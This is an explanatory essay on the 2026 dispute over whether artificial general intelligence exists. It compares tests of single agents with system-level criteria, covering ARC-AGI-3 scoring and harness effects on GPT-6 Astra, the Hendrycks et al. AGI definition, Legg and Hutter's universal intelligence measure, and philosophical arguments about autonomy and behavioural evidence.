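# Tests of single agents and criteria for whole systems in the dispute over whether AGI exists

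## The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, an artificial system with the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability, but the field has not agreed on a more exact definition. In 2026 several philosophers, company heads and AI researchers said that AGI already exists, while others looked at the same systems and denied it. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people are judging a single AI program working by itself or a whole system of programs, tools, organisations and people.

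### The claims of 2026

In early February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The four are academics at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. The comment is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text. Erika Johnson reported for the university that the four concluded that current LLMs are already AGI, because they show the same flexible competence that leads people to call an individual "generally intelligent". The philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced the comment on 3 February in a post titled *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

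Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they objected that Chen and colleagues had mistaken high test scores for general intelligence and had changed the meaning of AGI in order to declare it achieved. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made much the same complaint against a different opponent.

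That round began on 3 September, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He had once expected a single big moment, but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the trade press in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He had been even vaguer before the launch, when he told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the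 previous one, Astra or the next (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, but this time he tied the claim to Astra. The rest of the post was about hardware. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra's training and 400,000 more were to come. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI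 has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). A financial interest of that size is a good reason to ask what the claim is based on, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Within hours, Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to his own list of ten requirements, of which he thought Astra met one or two, as Business Today reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thinks Astra falls short of AGI. He told Information Age, for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because she thinks there is no stable standard for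 AGI against which to judge Astra.

Even the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit whose ARC-AGI-3 test gave Astra its most celebrated result, said it was not claiming AGI, though it called the performance meaningful progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's reason was that closed, rule-bound puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

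Some outsiders agreed that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester had published a definition with four stages, from "competent" to "perhaps superintelligent", and had forecast that the lowest would be reached between 2026 and 2030. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester's analysts judged that Astra had reached that stage, which requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. They accused Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came much earlier, with the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but already general. In the same article, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two pioneers of AGI research, doubted that today's machines qualify.

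Those who say AGI has arrived disagree by three years or more about when it did. By late November, some were making the stronger claim that superintelligence had arrived. Elon Musk said so after an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still could not drive a car unaided in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV, in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), noted that neither AGI nor superintelligence has a universally agreed threshold.

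### Where the term came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, as Scientific American recalls in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. The field instead built mostly specialized systems, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else.

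The physicist Mark Avrum Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" that same year, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Goertzel, Shane Legg and others popularized it in the early 2000s as a name for the work of researchers who wanted to return to the old goal of building real thinking machines. That goal was disreputable at the time, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about it was taken for "a nutcase".

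Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter formalized the idea in 2007, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. OpenAI's charter instead describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has also used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". A system might do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

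Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the older usage should settle the dispute, and that current systems fail its standards of flexibility and robustness. But the older definitions probably differ too much to settle it. AGI arrived several years ago by some of them, as Musser points out, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

### No agreed test

Because several definitions of AGI are in circulation, a person who announces AGI needs to say which one applies. The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web says Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. That phrase contains no test or threshold, so this account weakens at most one of the society's three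 criticisms of him.

Its other, broader finding is that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. There are several proposals. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a machine succeeds if people who converse with it by text take it for a human. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems instead of passing or failing them, with one scale for the breadth of a system's abilities and another for how well it performs. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten very different tasks and would count success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

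These proposals can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that people judged the LLM GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. If everyone accepted the imitation game, this result would have settled the dispute. But the same LLM could not have made the coffee, because it has no body. The AGI Society found many results for Astra on reasoning, software, science and office work, but no direct tests of it on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

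### What people are judging

Part of the confusion is that "an AI" can mean things of very different sizes. Suppose a company has to prepare its annual accounts.

A *model* is a trained neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output and stay fixed once training ends. GPT-6 Astra is, strictly speaking, a model. A model can draft a balance sheet from the text of the company's ledger, but it cannot fetch a bank statement by itself, and it retains nothing about the company once the exchange is over.

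A *harness* is the software around the model. It collects the bank statements and passes them to the model, saves the model's notes so that work can continue the next day, and enters figures in a spreadsheet when the model instructs it to. It also determines what the model can remember, which Forlini's nearly correct definition of a harness as a set of tools leaves out. The choice of harness can greatly affect scores. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another.

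When the two are combined and given a goal, they form an *agent*, which pursues the goal through a series of actions. For example, an agent told to produce the accounts reads the statements, finds two payments that match no invoice, searches the company's email for an explanation, corrects the ledger and continues until the books balance.

*Autonomy* is how much of this happens without people. It covers choosing the goal, breaking the task into steps, and correcting mistakes. These are separate, so an agent might plan the whole job unaided but still depend on a bookkeeper to notice that it has counted an invoice twice. The environment also matters. A practice ledger with ten planted errors is a closed environment, while a real company is an *open environment*, where nobody has listed the relevant facts, tools and difficulties in advance. For example, a supplier may have changed its name,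 or a missing receipt may be in somebody's car.

The company could instead use a *group of agents*. One matches payments to invoices, another values the stock, and another checks the others' work for errors. They may all run on copies of one model. The agents form a *sociotechnical system* together with the finance director who approves the figures, the outside auditor, the accounting rules and the company itself. Such a system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that work together and that an assessor treats as one thing.

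An *individual-agent test* requires one agent to succeed by its own actions. For example, the agent might be given a company's records and have to produce sound accounts from them. A *system-level criterion* applies to what connected agents, tools and perhaps people can do together. In the same example, the system would meet the criterion if it produced sound accounts, regardless of who or what did each part.

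### Five choices in every verdict

Anyone who says that AGI does or doesn't exist has made five choices, often without stating them. Rebecca Johnson came close to listing them when she analyzed the phrase "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, in which environments and under what conditions, and with what tools and memory.

1. The unit assessed. This is whatever the verdict is about: the model that drafts the balance sheet, the agent that does the job, the group of agents, or the finance department with its agents included. The unit is easy to blur. Within days of the September claims OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a celebrated question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society pointed out that a stronger internal model had found the proof, while Astra had formalised and verified it, so that the achievement is not simply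 Astra's.

2. The help allowed. The agent may or may not keep notes, use accounting software, put questions to the bookkeeper, or have a person repair its errors before anyone marks the result.

3. The human comparison. The rival could be an average adult, a qualified accountant, an accountant with a spreadsheet and colleagues, or an accounting firm. Walsh reached for an eight-year-old and LeCun for a teenager at the wheel. OpenAI's charter has only "humans".

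4. The tasks. A verdict might cover accounts, all office work, everything people do with their minds, or physical work as well. The charter's answer is economically valuable work, which, Johnson objects, favours what markets reward over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

5. The level of success required. The accounts might have to be right every year, or in most years, or merely good enough for a person to finish. Forrester settled for competence under close supervision, and Marcus and Brundage for eight tasks out of ten.

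People can agree on some of these and disagree on the rest. In September, Forrester and Marcus were both talking about Astra, not a whole company or economy. They disagreed about the tasks and the level of success required, which was enough for one to announce that AGI had arrived and the other to deny it.

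## Where the tested system begins and ends

Forrester and Marcus were both judging GPT-6 Astra, but they could still have disagreed about what counts as part of it. The problem is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended heavily on the choice of harness.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. By this definition, a system that knows a great deal could still fall short if it learns slowly. The foundation therefore tests learning, using games the player has never seen.

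The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the other 110 secret, half for a competition and half for testing commercial models. It calls the games for commercial models "semi-private" because the companies' servers have to receive them during a test.

At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move, by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last action. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, which later levels combine with others.

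The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. An AI that also takes 10 gets full marks. For a slower AI, the foundation divides the baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result, so 20 actions earn (10/20)² = 25% and 100 actions earn 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first to 5 for the last. An AI that matched people on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

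Only moves within the game count as actions. An AI can reason at length or run a program between moves without lowering its score, although this costs more money.

To measure how well people play the ARC-AGI-3 games, the ARC Prize Foundation invited about 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that participants had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had no code tools or scratch pad. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two had completed.

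The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that at least one person solved each game. The typical participant did much worse. On the public games, the foundation's figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. An AI that scores 100% has matched a typical successful player on every level, which few people would manage across all the games.

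### Two ways of running the same model

In the standard harness, the software sends the model the current grid as text, along with the available moves. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that ends with a move. The software carries out the move and deletes the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model receives the new grid and the notes from its earlier replies, so it keeps only what it wrote down.

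The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers. OpenAI's system keeps the model's private reasoning after each move and makes it available to the model on the next turn, but ARC Prize cannot read it. When the history grows too long, a feature called compaction condenses it so the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (here to the nearest thousand dollars):

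| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The provider's harness gave a much higher score at every effort level and cost less. With it, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation does not average over repeated runs, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more in all six rows.

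Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the standard harness. ARC Prize does not explain why the score rose from 35.2%. If the model did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so compaction or some other feature must have raised the score.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitted making the same comparison and noted that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

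OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They traced the low score to two features of the official harness. It deleted Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol eventually lost the record of its early moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

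For comparison, OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Comparing any of these figures directly with Astra's would be rash, because the public and semi-private games differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's paper says the semi-private games are harder, but its current testing policy says the public ones are.

OpenAI's experiment also casts some doubt on earlier explanations of why models failed. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, attributed the failures to the models. In one game, GPT-5.5 named the right idea but then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong without committing to it. This may have happened partly because the software kept deleting its reasoning. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7's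 failures, since it tended to stick to a wrong theory.

### Which harness is fairer?

A minimal harness lets people compare different companies' models under the same conditions. It also exposes weaknesses that a more elaborate one might hide. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, because it shouldn't need special help with each new kind of task.

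The foundation worries mainly that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who designed it. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, but it is weak evidence of general ability because the same model and harness scored 0% on the other.

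OpenAI defends its own harness by arguing that it reflects how people use its models. ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, retain private reasoning and summarise long histories, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. OpenAI also argues that a benchmark rarely measures a model in isolation, and the foundation's own test supports this. The foundation wrote in its paper that official scores would involve no harness, but software always turned the grid into text, passed on the instructions and limited how much history the model could see. The foundation now calls this arrangement a "standard harness", which is more accurate.

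OpenAI's argument calls for some caution because the company benefits from higher scores and outsiders cannot check exactly what its hidden reasoning carries from one turn to the next. The Next Web adds that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This complaint seems a little unfair because, as the article notes, any developer can use the same features.

Suppose one of the San Francisco testers were in the model's position, forgetting all her thoughts after every move and keeping only a record of her moves and whatever she had written down. She would probably do badly, and few people would take her score as a fair measure of how well she could reason. The real testers remembered what they had been thinking. Business Standard compares the reasoning that the provider's harness preserves to a person's memory of what they have just tried. If the aim is to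 compare Astra with those testers, the provider's harness looks fairer.

The standard harness still measures something worth knowing. If the forgetful tester learned to write excellent notes, that would be a sign of intelligence. Astra did this rather well, inventing a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. But the human testers used a different skill. They had no notes but could remember their own private thoughts, which Astra could not do.

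The comparison with a person doesn't wholly favour OpenAI either. An ordinary player remembers roughly what happened 50 moves ago but could not recite the colour of every cell. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol could look back over an exact record of up to 175,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) before compaction began, which is better than human recall in at least one respect. The model also relies on other software to store its earlier reasoning and supply it again at each turn, whereas a person's memory is in their head. It isn't obvious how much this difference matters, since philosophers disagree even about whether a notebook can be part of somebody's mind.

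The foundation now publishes both results. That is probably the best it can do, because the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with its rivals and the provider's harness is better for comparing it with people.

### Can memory aids hide a missing ability?

Neither harness gives Astra a lasting memory of its own. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter view, treating the lack of such memory as a serious gap and warning that the aids that make up for it can mislead people about how general a system is. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus.

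They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its cognitive abilities. To make this measurable, they turn to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests go together. The authors take ten broad abilities from it and adapt human tests for each. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and only a total of 100% is AGI. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

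| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, plans, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2% | 4% |
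| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

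GPT-5's 57% appears to be the latest official score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, and the November 2026 paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from the original study. The figure is therefore a poor guide to Astra. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that closing the remaining gaps would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that some AI would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

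GPT-5's zero for memory storage matters most here. The model could use new information during a conversation but could not store it permanently, which Hendrycks and colleagues liken to amnesia. Developers get round this by giving the model a very long text to work from, such as all the code for a program. They also connect models to search tools, because models often misremember facts or make them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another and makes the system look more general than it is. They expect the long-text approach to fail on tasks that depend on days or weeks of experience, and they do not accept looking something up as a substitute for remembering it.

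By this standard, the provider's harness is a contortion too. But the objection does little to weaken the ARC-AGI-3 result. The games are short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so they need little of the kind of memory that Hendrycks and colleagues mean. The objection would matter much more for an accounting agent that had to remember in December what a supplier told it in January.

It is also unclear whether the missing memory must be inside the original model. The paper proposing the definition suggests that it could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The paper objects to systems that look things up without learning, but this distinction is hard to test. One of its sample questions asks what the user discussed with somebody yesterday. An agent with good notes could answer it, so the assessor would have to decide whether the notes count. *Definitional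 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform when someone prompts it.

Other critics have focused on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that a simple average allows excellence in one ability to hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it. But the problem affects only how close to AGI a system seems to be, because AGI requires 100% and a system with a zero in any ability cannot qualify.

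### Rules for drawing the boundary

Anyone who wants to test "one model" needs a rule for what counts as part of it. Several rules are reasonable, but each works poorly for at least one real case.

The strictest rule counts only the model's weights. It excludes outside help during the test but not during training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar puzzles, since it developed the model after the format of the games became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained for the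 benchmark. But if it did, a weights-only rule would count that preparation as the model's own ability, while excluding the same knowledge if a harness supplied it.

Another option is to give every model the same minimal interface, but identical conditions aren't always fair. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with its earlier reasoning available, so an interface that deletes that reasoning puts it at a disadvantage against models that depend less on theirs.

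A tester could instead accept whatever the company supplies behind its API, the interface through which other people's programs use the model. This rule is simple, but nobody outside the company can see what is there, and the ARC Prize Foundation concedes that a model might use tools behind the API during a test. Techniques can also move from outside the API to behind it. According to the foundation, step-by-step reasoning began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. The rule would count step-by-step reasoning as outside help for GPT-3 but as part of the model in o1.

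François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, prefers to judge the software by its purpose. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, he would exclude harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every API user. OpenAI's two settings clearly qualify. Schema, a harness from Impossible Research and two universities, is harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schema raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the weights. The team reran the games on which Sol had done poorly, at a higher setting, and kept the better result. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. The team presented Schema as a way to play ARC-AGI-3,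 but its method is close to ordinary scientific practice, and the later paper *Schema* (2026) covers three benchmarks.

The opposite problem arises with software that its makers describe as general. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the makers of Strands Agents write that Opus 5 achieved that score with the same harness developers use every day. But they also used methods from PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers had helped test ARC-AGI-3 early on. Chollet's rule doesn't specify how much adaptation turns a general tool into a special-purpose one.

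If the purpose is to compare AI with people, it seems natural to allow the AI only what the people had. This rule would exclude Astra's runs in PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But the testers had no scratch pad either, so a strict version of the rule would also exclude the notes that Astra relies on in the standard harness. If the human comparison were instead a programmer with a computer, the rule would allow Astra to write and execute code.

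Finally, one could count anything the agent makes for itself as part of the system. Astra's maze programs would then belong to Astra, even though somebody else supplied the programming tools. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harder case, in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, it started without any hand-built tools. The skills are the agent's own work, but people designed the software that lets it write and keep them. If somebody gave those skills to a fresh copy of the same model, it would be hard to say whether the copy had learned them or had merely received useful tools.

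## Whether general intelligence requires acting on one's own

An assessor who has decided what belongs to an AI system still has to decide how much it must do without a person's direction. An accounting agent typically waits until somebody gives it a job. This might be no more relevant to its intelligence than waiting for instructions is to an employee's, or it might mean that the agent lacks something important. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that AGI exists, partly because they don't think intelligence requires autonomy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think AGI has always meant systems that pursue goals by themselves, but the 2007 definition they cite only partly supports this claim.

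### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared ten definitions of human intelligence and noticed that they describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings that nobody could fully anticipate. They therefore define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

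- π (pi) is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible response, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment in a set called E. The set contains every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards can't total more than 1.
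- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people also reward this. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

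To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments. In one, the agent earns rewards by pressing the left button. In another, it earns them by pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess.

| Environment | Complexity (K) | Weight | Reward for a chess program | Reward for a simple learner | Reward for a learner that remembers its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
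| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.128** | **0.141** |

The chess program plays perfectly, but its total score is less than a hundredth of either learner's because it scores nothing in the simple environments, which carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards.

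Without the weights, the totals would be 1, 1.4 and 1.8, so the learners would still win, but not by much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Complexity also depends on the language used to write the shortest program. In a language with a built-in command for chess, describing the game might take only 2 bits, and the chess program would win with a score of 0.25. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

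No one can calculate the exact score either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A bigger limitation for the dispute about AGI is that the scale has no set score for general intelligence, or even for a human being. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score very high, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

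The measure presupposes an agent that acts, and in many environments what the agent does now affects what it can earn later. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns a much larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter write that succeeding in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator", so they prefer tasks like this to the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles in which the answers don't affect what happens next.

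But the agent doesn't choose its goal, which is always to collect as much as possible of the reward the environment supplies. It doesn't start the interaction either, because the environment always moves first. A chatbot can therefore count as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, and Legg and Hutter mention chatbots among the systems they would like to measure.

### Chen and colleagues' argument

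Chen and colleagues use no formula. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Individual humans have general intelligence.
3. People infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge AI in the same way.
4. Current LLMs provide stronger evidence of this kind than people demand of each other.
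5. Autonomy, which LLMs lack, is not part of intelligence.
6. Therefore, current LLMs have general intelligence.

Several philosophers criticised these steps in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Even the claim about humans drew an objection. Chen and colleagues think Turing would have accepted that claim, but Kenny Easwaran was not convinced, because Turing had a precise idea of a universal computing machine and it isn't clear that he would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Easwaran's objection matters little to the present dispute, since hardly any of those who deny that AGI exists argue that people lack general intelligence too.

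Tim Maudlin objects to relying on behaviour to judge intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks we can reasonably trust behaviour more in humans, because we know their answers come from brains like our own. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

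Legg and Hutter had considered the same look-up table, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block, and said they did not care how such a machine worked. If it could succeed in a huge range of environments, it would be intelligent by their definition. Maudlin is probably right that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". But Chen and colleagues need behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, and it can be good evidence even if an impossible machine could fake it. Maudlin replies that LLMs show an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

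Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into levels, including what they call Turing-test-level proficiency and performance comparable to that of human experts. They think that no single test is decisive but that the evidence accumulates. They are surely right that people ask for much less evidence from each other, since most of us would assume that a new neighbour was generally intelligent without seeing her exam results.

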